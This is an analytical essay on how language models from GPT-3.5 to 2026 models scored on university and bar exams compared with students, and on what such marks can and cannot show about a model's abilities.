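In results from 2025, GPT-4o averaged two marks above the first-year mathematics students at UCL, and o1-preview passed two ETH exams that GPT-4o failed.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

GPT-3.5 could pass exams but ranked low among students. At Minnesota it answered 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions. According to TaxProf Blog (2023), a student with its C+ average would have earned credit towards the degree but been placed on academic probation. At Tübingen it passed by half a point.

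GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on six of the ten Tübingen exercises, gaining 5 points in total, and worse on two, losing 1.5. The largest gain came on an exercise that included finding the shortest paths through a network, which GPT-4 did using the code for the network's drawing. One of the losses was on the dynamic programming exercise, where GPT-3.5 had done very well. Bordt and von Luxburg rated GPT-4 level with the average student, but they based this on a single attempt marked without blinding.

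At Durham, GPT-4's average was above the usual pass mark of 40% and GPT-3.5's was just below it. On the pandemic-era papers, which relied less on recall, GPT-4's average dropped from 50.8% to 47.5% and GPT-3.5's from 41.6% to 33.6%. Yeadon and Halliday found no clear decline in scores from first-year to master's papers.

In the Durham study, 30% of GPT-4's answers and 40% of GPT-3.5's scored zero. Without those answers, the averages rise to 65.6% and 56.7%, which Yeadon and Halliday took as a sign that the models could give students useful hints. But a student cannot tell in advance which answers will score zero. Some of the zeros may also be due to missing diagrams or earlier parts of a question, so the higher averages are also a poor measure of the models' ability.

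GPT-4 did much better against the psychology students at Reading. Its median mark was higher than theirs in all four first- and second-year modules, and across all five modules it averaged just over half a degree class higher. Only 16% of students scored above GPT-4's median for their module. These students could use notes, the internet and possibly AI, so GPT-4 might have ranked higher against a supervised class.

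Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4% chance that GPT-4's submissions would outperform the same number of randomly chosen student submissions. This figure compares the medians of whole groups, mostly of 14 to 16 scripts, but is easily mistaken for the chance that one GPT-4 script beats one student's. Comparing group medians turns a moderate advantage into near certainty. If 16% of students score above GPT-4's median, a random group of 16 would need at least eight of them for its own median to be higher, which happens only about 0.2% of the time. The chance was close to 100% in four modules and 19% in the third-year module, and 83.4% is roughly the average of the five.

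The third-year result is based on only three GPT-4 essays and 42 students. Scarfe and colleagues say it is consistent with GPT-4 struggling with abstract reasoning, but they are wary of concluding much from it. The essay format alone does not explain the result, because GPT-4 outscored the students on a second-year essay exam.

### The Thai mock bar exam

The Thai study had a stronger design than most of the university studies. Forty-two law students and practitioners preparing for the bar exam answered three essay questions by hand, under supervision, in three hours. Eight models each answered the same questions once, without tools. The researchers transcribed the models' answers into the same type of booklet and shuffled them in with the human answers, and the examiners did not know that any came from a model. The examiners had written the questions for the occasion, so the models could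 not have seen them in training.

The models' average was 1.08 points higher than the candidates', but the standard error of that gap is about 2.0, so it could easily be chance. The models' scores also varied widely. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 out of 30, one point less than the best candidate, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8. Three models reached the pass mark of 15 according to the paper's list of scores, although its text gives the number as two. Of the 42 candidates, 15 passed, about the same proportion as three out of eight models.

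The models did worse than the candidates on a question about partnerships and better on the other two questions. The partnership question required separating the rules on how partners run a business among themselves from those on their liability to outsiders. Two models scored zero on it, and Gemini scored 9 out of 10.

All three examiners also marked the full set of answers from five participants. On three answers about a company director's authority, one examiner gave 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. All three examiners accepted the final conclusion, but each answer omitted the decisive section of the law. The official scale allows 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but it has no rule for scoring such an omission.

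One of the two more generous examiners marked this question for all the models and candidates, so the comparison between them was still fair. The number of passes was less certain, because GPT-5.4 Pro passed with 16 points, 7 of them from this question. If its answer had the same omission, the strict examiner could have failed it. A second marking by language models would not have exposed the problem, because none of the 26 models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tried as markers reproduced the strict reading.

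### Whether law exam results have levelled off

o3 got much better grades than GPT-4-turbo on the Maryland exams, and its worst grade was only one step below GPT-4-turbo's best. The exams were different and the marking was not fully blind, but neither is likely to explain such a large improvement.

The change from o3 to GPT-5.5 is much harder to interpret. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) lists o3's grades as three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. TaxProf Blog lists GPT-5.5's as "two A+s, three As, two As" and a B+. Presumably either the three As or the two As were A-minuses. If an A counts as 4 points and each step is worth a third of a point, o3 averaged 3.79. GPT-5.5 averaged higher either way, at 3.92 with two A-minuses or 3.88 with three.

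The Maryland professors suggest that GPT-5.5 may have done worse than o3 "depending on the metric". It got one fewer A+. They also argue that one of o3's low grades resulted from a ruling that came after its training, and another from a missing part of the instructions. Without those two grades, o3's average rises to 4.0. A fair comparison would also drop those two courses for GPT-5.5, but the published summary identifies only its tax grade. If GPT-5.5 took the same eight courses and got two A-minuses, its average on the remaining six could be from 3.78 to 4.06.

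Eight grades a year are too few to show whether the models improved. If each year's exams are treated as a sample, GPT-5.5's lead of 0.125 points has a 95% interval from about −0.36 to +0.61, so the true change could be a drop of one grade step or a rise of almost two. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reported the plateau but left out the professors' caveat that it may be noise.

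The grading scale also hides any improvement beyond an A+. On the three exams where o3 got an A+, a better model could only get the same grade. The professors call GPT-5.5's results "far short of superhuman", but even answers far better than any student's would get only an A+. The points awarded before the curve would show such a lead. The curve also compares the model with a different class each year, so its grade can change even if its answers are equally good.

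Marking is also uncertain, by about as much as the difference in dispute. If one of o3's A+s had been an A, the two models would have had the same number of top grades. In *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, the law professor Posner says that every exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades" and that the marks given to the first exam in a batch influence the ones that follow.

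The professors think other legal benchmarks support a plateau, but scores also level off when models reach a test's maximum score. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* documents a model with full marks on a US law school admission test, so no later model can score higher. The Maryland grades therefore don't establish whether progress on law exams stopped or continued after o3.

### When a model nears full marks

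GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model. No published study appears to have tested the models of late 2026 on a university exam taken by a student cohort and marked blind. In September 2026, Habibullah and colleagues had two suitable computer science exams, the larger taken by 1,038 students, but tested language models only as markers.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence in an exam subject. It collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, which could run code in both conditions, got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. The study had no human cohort and graded only the final answers. Still, Durham's 49.4% from 2023 clearly does not indicate how well current models would do in physics.

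Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. They checked with the specialists who had supplied the problems and found that the specialists' solutions contained the errors and Astra's answers were correct. Astra's one remaining failure was a problem that asked for an equation to fit a given curve. No model solved it, and the researchers admit that its solution plays on the wording of the question.

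Errors in a mark scheme matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the official answers are wrong, and a marker who follows them rejects every correct answer to those questions. A model that is really right 60% of the time loses 40 points through its own mistakes and

0.04 × 60 = 2.4 points

through the scheme's, so the scheme accounts for about 6% of what it loses. A model that is right 99% of the time loses 1 point through its own mistakes and almost 4 through the scheme's. About 80% of its lost marks are then undeserved, and it scores 95% instead of 99%.

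Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the scheme introduces a bias, because it can restore marks that the model lost unfairly but cannot find marks that the model gained by making the same mistake as the scheme. Such shared mistakes are possible in TheoPhysEval because some specialists used AI tools to help solve their problems. In an exam study, a second lecturer should also re-solve a random sample of the questions on which the model and the scheme agree. Any correction must also apply to the students' scripts.

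When models score near full marks, only a few questions separate them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 physics problems with web search, and Astra solved all of those plus three more. If the two models were equally able, three such differences would all favour the same model a quarter of the time. Chandra and colleagues also ran each model only once per condition. GLM 5.3 scored 26 without web search and 21 with it, largely because an early sign error in the web search run carried through a set of linked problems.

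Some marking scales also have few marks at the top. At Reading, the only marks above 75 are 85, 95 and 100, so a small difference of opinion about an excellent answer can change its mark by 10 points. Researchers can get more information by showing markers two strong answers to the same question, without saying who wrote them, and asking which is better. A harder paper also helps, if students can still answer enough of it to serve as a reference.

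### Which comparisons between studies are sound

Comparing percentages from different universities is an unreliable way to measure models' progress. In 2023, GPT-4 was about average at Tübingen, well below average at Durham and above most students at Reading. The subject, questions, students and marking all differed, and together these differences changed its standing about as much as a new generation of models might.

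The size of an improvement also depends on the exam. Martínez notes that in OpenAI's results, GPT-4 was 80 percentile points ahead of GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, 40 ahead on the LSAT and level with it on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The bar exam figure relied on a comparison group that made GPT-4 look better, but the LSAT and GRE results also differ widely from each other.

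The most reliable comparisons are between models that answered the same questions and had the same markers. The Thai study meets this standard for its eight models, and the ETH study meets it for GPT-4o and o1-preview. The Durham study comes close, excluding the three modules where staff marked only GPT-4's answers. The Tübingen study falls short because only GPT-3.5's answers were marked blind.

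Maryland's yearly rounds involve the same law school and many of the same professors, but different exams and classes. Comparing the rounds can reveal a large improvement, such as the one from GPT-4-turbo to o3, but cannot reliably detect a change of one grade step.

### Building a series that can be compared

A department that wants to track progress should give old and new models the same papers and have all the answers marked together. With eight papers, three scripts per model on each, and marks that vary about as much as they did at UCL, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.2 marks. It would be about 5.5 marks if each model took a different set of eight papers, because one set might suit its model better.

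If the company has withdrawn the old model, the department can copy out the old model's saved responses again and mix them in with the new model's. It should not rely on the old marks. Suppose the old responses averaged 62 in 2024 and average 65 when staff mark them again in 2026, alongside a new model that averages 70. Of the 8-mark difference between 62 and 70, 5 marks are improvement and 3 come from more generous marking.

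Some of the original students' scripts should go into the same pile, with the students' permission, to show whether the marking standard has also changed for human work.

The papers have to stay offline between rounds, but the questions may still leak. The department can check for leaks by adding a new paper each year and giving it to both models while the old model is still available. If the new model's lead is much larger on the old papers than on the new paper, it may have seen the old questions in training.

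## What an exam mark says about a model's ability

When a student gets 71 in an exam, the university concludes that the student knows the subject well. If it then learns that the student saw the questions the night before, it throws out the mark, although the answers are no less correct. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* uses the example of cheating to argue that a test score means nothing by itself and matters only for the inferences people can draw from it. A model's 71 may not support the same inferences as a student's, even if the questions were new and the marking was blind.

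### The argument behind a student's mark

In educational testing, validity is whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. The testing theorist Michael Kane argues that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the score, not to the exam itself, so the same mark can support one conclusion but not another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this account to machine learning. In this approach, researchers first state the conclusion they want to draw and list the conditions under which it would follow. They then collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, which is useless if one fails.

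*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the subject, describes three of Kane's steps. The score has to capture the performance, the total has to reflect the whole area that the test covers, and the result has to carry over to real life. For a student's closed-book exam, the argument has roughly four premises:

1. The marks reward understanding.
2. The questions are a fair sample of the subject.
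3. Students have limited memory and time, so they can't do well just by reciting answers.
4. People who can do these tasks can usually do related ones.

The premises are only roughly true of students, because some cram or guess which topics will come up. But universities have taught many students and know what those with good marks usually go on to do. They have no such record for language models, so each premise needs its own evidence for a model.

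### What the marks reward

At UCL, GPT-4o often did the algebra correctly and then gave the wrong numbers. Walker and colleagues mention questions on eigenvalues, which are numbers that students calculate from a matrix by solving an equation. For a small matrix, the equation might be x² − 7x + 10 = 0, with solutions 2 and 5. A candidate who derives the equation and then writes 2 and 4 has shown nearly everything the lecturer wanted to test.

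Suppose the mark scheme gives nine marks for the method and one for the answer. A model that always makes a mistake in the last line scores 90% and never produces a correct answer. The 90% is a fair measure of how well it knows the method, but it would badly mislead an engineer who needs correct answers. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting how many final answers were correct.

The ETH graders' comments show a different gap between marks and understanding. Ding and colleagues sorted the models' errors into three types. Unjustified claims are plausible but lack a proper argument, misleading claims are wrong but presented as valid reasoning, and mathematical errors include bad algebra and misapplied theorems. The table shows how many of the eight exercises had each type of error.

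| Type of error | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified claims | 7 | 3 |
| Misleading claims | 6 | 1 |
| Mathematical errors | 5 | 3 |

o1-preview got close to full marks on the first exercise of the second exam despite making at least one unjustified claim, because the mark scheme did not explicitly penalise such claims. In another exercise, GPT-4o stated a complicated recursive formula without showing the steps that lead to it. A marker might assume that a student had derived the formula on scrap paper, but a model may have reproduced it from memory. Ding and colleagues classified only the models' errors, so their table can't show whether students made fewer unjustified claims.

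Similar evidence about later models comes from puzzles rather than university exams. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI systems, described it in a 2025 keynote, written up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her group showed people and three reasoning models, including o3, pairs of coloured grids and asked them to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, apply it to a new grid, and state it. When their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. If a model and a person each solved 80 of 100 puzzles, the model would have stated the intended rule in about 56 and the person in about 72.

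This result is a more serious problem for benchmarks that check only the final answer than for written exams, where a marker can deduct marks for a wrong reason if the mark scheme allows it.

### What the questions leave out

Lecturers write questions that separate strong students from weak ones, so they rarely test things that every student can do, such as following a simple instruction. In a UCL logic question, GPT-4o had to rewrite a formula without certain symbols, and it often kept using them. In an invented example, students might have to express "every number has property P" without the word "every", and a correct answer would be "there is no number that lacks property P". Most students who get this wrong can't handle the logic, and few ignore the restriction. An exam without such a question would not reveal this weakness, so its mark would overstate how useful the model is.

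A total also depends on how many questions each topic has. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out that the MMLU benchmark has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A model that is better at law can therefore get the higher average despite being much worse at chemistry. Exams have the same problem with students, but it matters less because students who are good at one topic tend to be good at the others.

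The marks from Tübingen show how different a model's strengths can be. Bordt and von Luxburg give the points for each of the ten exercises, which were worth 40 points in total. The table starts with the exercise on which students averaged the most points.

| Exercise | Students' average | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 1 | 0 |
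| 8 | 2.9 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23.9 | 20.5 | 24 |

GPT-4's total was almost the same as the average student's, but it scored zero on exercise 6, one of the easier ones for students, and twice the students' average on exercise 9, one of the hardest. The students' average marks on the exercises add up to 24.6 rather than the printed 23.9, which rounding can't explain, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

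Across the ten exercises, GPT-3.5's points correlate with the students' averages at only about 0.2 and GPT-4's at about 0.3, while the two models' points correlate with each other at 0.87. The exercises that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the other, whether or not students found them hard. These figures come from only one attempt by each model at ten exercises, and both models came from the same company. Much of the difference between the models and the students may also be due to format, because the models struggled mainly where they had to draw a graph or set out the steps of an algorithm.

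Both models are now old, but newer ones are not clearly more like students in this respect. In the Thai mock bar exam of 2026, eight recent models did worse than the candidates on the partnership question and better on the other two.

### Equal totals, different chances

Testing specialists call this pattern differential item functioning. It occurs when candidates from two groups have the same overall ability but different expected marks on a question. Specialists usually look for it to find questions that are unfair to a group, such as people taking the test in a second language.

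In an invented example, an exam has five calculation questions and five proof questions, each worth 10 marks. Students who score 60 in total average 7 on each calculation and 5 on each proof. A model averages 9 on the calculations and 3 on the proofs, so it also scores 60:

5 × 9 + 5 × 3 = 60.

The next year, the lecturer sets three calculations and seven proofs. The students score 3 × 7 + 7 × 5 = 56, and the model scores 3 × 9 + 7 × 3 = 48. With seven calculations and three proofs, the students would score 64 and the model 72. The same mark of 60 is therefore a less precise guide to the model's marks than to the students' when the mix of questions changes.

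A department can test for this with its own marks. For each question, it adds up every candidate's marks on the rest of the exam and picks the students whose total is close to the model's. It then compares their marks on the question with the model's. Suppose 30 such students average 5.0 on a proof, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and five responses from the model average 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the gap is

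√(2.5²/30 + 1.0²/5) ≈ 0.64,

and the gap of 2.2 marks is more than three times as large. On 33 questions, one or two gaps would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so a single borderline result means little.

A large gap shows that the model differs from the average student with the same total, but some students may differ just as much, because they also have strengths and weaknesses. To check, the department can work out how far each student's marks are from those expected for someone with the same total, square the gaps and add them up. It can then do the same for a few of the model's scripts and count how many students have larger sums. It should use single scripts from the model, because averaging five responses removes much of the luck that remains in a student's marks.

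The full test requires each student's marks on every question. Walker and colleagues published the distribution of marks for each question, but not which marks belonged to the same student, so only UCL can run the test.

Sühr and colleagues use a stricter condition called measurement invariance. If X is the mark on a question, ξ the ability that the test is supposed to measure and g a group of candidates, then

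F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of marks. In words, once a candidate's ability is known, the group provides no further information about the likely mark. Psychologists usually test this by estimating how strongly each answer depends on the ability in each group. That takes many candidates of varying ability, and five responses from one model are not a group of this kind. Testing many models would help, but it is unclear which ones to include. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from the same few originals.

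### Memory and time

A closed-book exam can measure students' understanding partly because they can remember so little. A student who has forgotten a proof has to reconstruct it, and one who can do so probably understands it. Mitchell (2023) argues in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* that this reasoning does not apply to models, which can retain vast amounts of text related to the questions.

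Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) that memorisation is a spectrum. Even if a model was not trained on the exact exam questions, it will have been trained on many similar ones, so it can answer with shallower reasoning than a student needs. They add that professional exams overemphasise subject knowledge, which is what models are best at.

Recall is still useful to anyone whose problems resemble those in the training data. A lawyer who asks about a settled rule doesn't care whether the model derived or remembered it. Relying on recall becomes a weakness when the world changes, as it did for o3 at Maryland, where the exam depended on a Supreme Court ruling that the model had not seen.

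The argument that models succeed by memory has also become much weaker as a general explanation. In the physics study by Chandra and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of 50 unpublished research calculations without searching the web. It surely drew on known methods, as a physicist would, but it could not have memorised the solutions. Current models can therefore do far more than recite. However, we can't tell from the mark alone whether a model worked out a particular exam answer or remembered it.

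Time limits also affect students and models differently. A student who finishes a hard paper in two hours has shown some fluency, because a less fluent one would run out of time. The limit doesn't test this in a model that answers in minutes. But the limit does restrict the exam to short tasks, so a good mark gives little indication of whether a model could keep a project consistent for several weeks. For students, the university also has coursework and a dissertation as evidence.

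### From exam questions to related tasks

Lecturers assume that a student who solves one problem could solve another like it. In 2023, Mitchell tested whether this holds for ChatGPT. A Wharton business school professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on a final exam question. Mitchell wrote a new question on the same concept with different wording, and ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's post reports that the next model, GPT-4, answered Mitchell's version correctly every time.

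Mitchell's keynote describes a larger test with a collaborator, Martha Lewis. They gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", using both the ordinary alphabet and invented ones that reordered some letters or replaced letters with symbols. People did about as well with the invented alphabets as with the ordinary one, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. An earlier study had found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on the original puzzles.

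A more recent test used problems in statics, the study of forces on objects at rest. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) had ChatGPT generate 25 questions, then redrew them as diagrams and finally changed the numbers. ChatGPT-5 solved all 25 in text, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT wrote them. It solved 17 with diagrams and 15 with diagrams and new numbers.

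The drop from 25 to 17 is large for questions that a student would regard as the same. Culleton and Chang attribute it mainly to the model's trouble with multi-step reasoning and with using information from the diagram consistently. Weak reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the model had solved all ten multi-step questions when they were given as text. The further drop to 15 after the numbers changed is poor evidence that the model had been recalling answers. Its score on multi-step questions rose from four to six, so much of the movement looks like chance.

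Exam researchers can build this kind of test into their own study by pairing some questions with a slightly altered version that has a different answer. UCL's question about whether matrices with positive determinant and positive trace form a subgroup is a good candidate, because removing the trace condition changes the answer from no to yes. A model that merely recognises the type of question may give the same answer to both versions, whereas one that follows the mathematics should get both right. Guessing would succeed on both only a quarter of the time. GPT-4o could reliably give standard examples of groups with eight elements but was unreliable on the subgroup question, which suggests that it could reproduce the usual examples better than it could judge an unfamiliar case. Students should answer both versions too, since some of them will also have learned by rote.

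### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean the robot is dead. In their view, psychological and educational tests work only for the population their designers calibrated them on. A score from outside that population may not measure the same trait, or any trait.

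The argument is strongest for personality tests. Agreeing with "I am the life of the party" is useful only as a sign of how a person behaves elsewhere, and a model might agree for unrelated reasons. A correct proof is different because producing proofs is part of what the lecturer wants to measure. A mark for it is direct evidence that the model can do such tasks, whatever process produced the answer. This is the best reply to the critics, and Sühr and colleagues accept part of it. They say comparing models with people on human tests can give valuable insight into what models can do, and they object mainly to treating the scores as measurements of human-like traits.

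The reply covers only tasks similar to those on the exam, and the results with diagrams and reworded questions show that tasks that look similar to a person may not be similar for a model. Readers who learn that a model matches the average student may also assume that it can do other things an average student can do, such as notice an absurd answer or ask about an unclear question. The reply doesn't justify that assumption, because the exam tested neither ability.

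Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that exams don't resemble professional work, since lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. They would rather study professionals doing real work with AI tools. Such studies are better for finding out whether a model is useful at work, but they are a slower and less controlled way to test whether it can do first-year analysis, and their results depend on the professionals as well as the model.

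Sühr and colleagues also warn that exam results encourage misplaced trust in models. Their example is three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The incident shows the danger of relying on a model without checking its output, but Sühr and colleagues give no evidence that exam results led the lawyers to do so.

Their alternative, tests designed specifically for AI, is still mostly a research programme. They list several unsolved problems, including whether a model should count as an individual or a population and how a test could stay valid while models change so quickly. Existing human tests at least have known content and a large body of research behind them, which is why Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, calls it tempting to use them. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Davis recommends studying a model's particular strengths and weaknesses instead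 of looking for a single score. Marks for each question are well suited to that.

### What would make the inference stronger

Researchers have the same dispute about benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for it. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable measure, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. It is also evidence of construct validity if a test's results correlate with results on tests of similar abilities and not with results on tests of different ones.

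University exams have good face validity, and a full year's papers have fairly good content validity for that year's syllabus. For models, there is little evidence from correlations. A department might expect a model that is good at Real Analysis to do well in Integration, which builds on it. But at UCL, GPT-4o scored far higher in Real Analysis than in Integration, although missing information about the course explains at least part of the gap.

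Psychologists call a set of such predictions a nomological network, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for using them with language models. Scores on many AI tests rise together, but Sühr and colleagues warn that this may only show that larger models with more training data do better at everything. A prediction is more convincing if it would probably fail unless the model had the ability in question. For example, a model with high marks in probability should also find the mistake in a flawed probability argument it has not seen before.

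Rankings of models tend to carry over to new tests better than the scores themselves. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. An exam result such as "o1-preview did better than GPT-4o" may therefore be safer to generalise than a mark of 62%. Sühr and colleagues caution that the order is stable only among models with the same training data, so the finding does not support ranking models against people. GPT-4o's estimated rank among the UCL students ranged from the 20th to the 93rd percentile, depending on the module.

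### Claims in order of the evidence they need

A more general conclusion has to meet more conditions. The claims below run from easiest to hardest to support, with UCL's GPT-4o as the example.

1. "It would have passed this exam." This needs only typical responses and sound marking. UCL's results support it for all eight exams. Even in Integration, the model's average was more than three standard deviations above the usual pass mark of 40.
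2. "It does about as well as these students on these exams." The students must have sat the exams under supervision, and there must be enough responses to estimate the model's average. The claim is true of UCL's overall average but false of most single modules.
3. "It would do as well on next year's exams." Researchers need to test the same model on new papers for the same modules. Marks for each question would show how far the result depends on the mix of topics.
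4. "It can do first-year mathematics." This also requires reworded and altered questions, problems in other formats, and a count of correct final answers. GPT-4o's false proofs and its confusion of 40 with 41 are evidence against an unqualified claim.
5. "It understands first-year mathematics." People disagree about what understanding requires, so researchers should say what they mean. They could question the model about its own answers, as in an oral exam, and ask it to find errors in other people's proofs. They should also run control experiments to rule out shortcuts. Some critics would still want to know how the model produces its answers.
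6. "It has a graduate's competence." First-year exams cover a small part of this. The evidence would have to include later years, a dissertation or long project, and learning material that was not in the training data. The comparison should be with graduates who have their usual books and software.
7. "An employer should give it a graduate's work." Here the employer also has to know how much the model's errors would cost and how often someone would catch them. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a decision based on test scores should be fair to different groups and have no harmful wider effects. A trial in the workplace could provide some of this evidence, but more exams could not.
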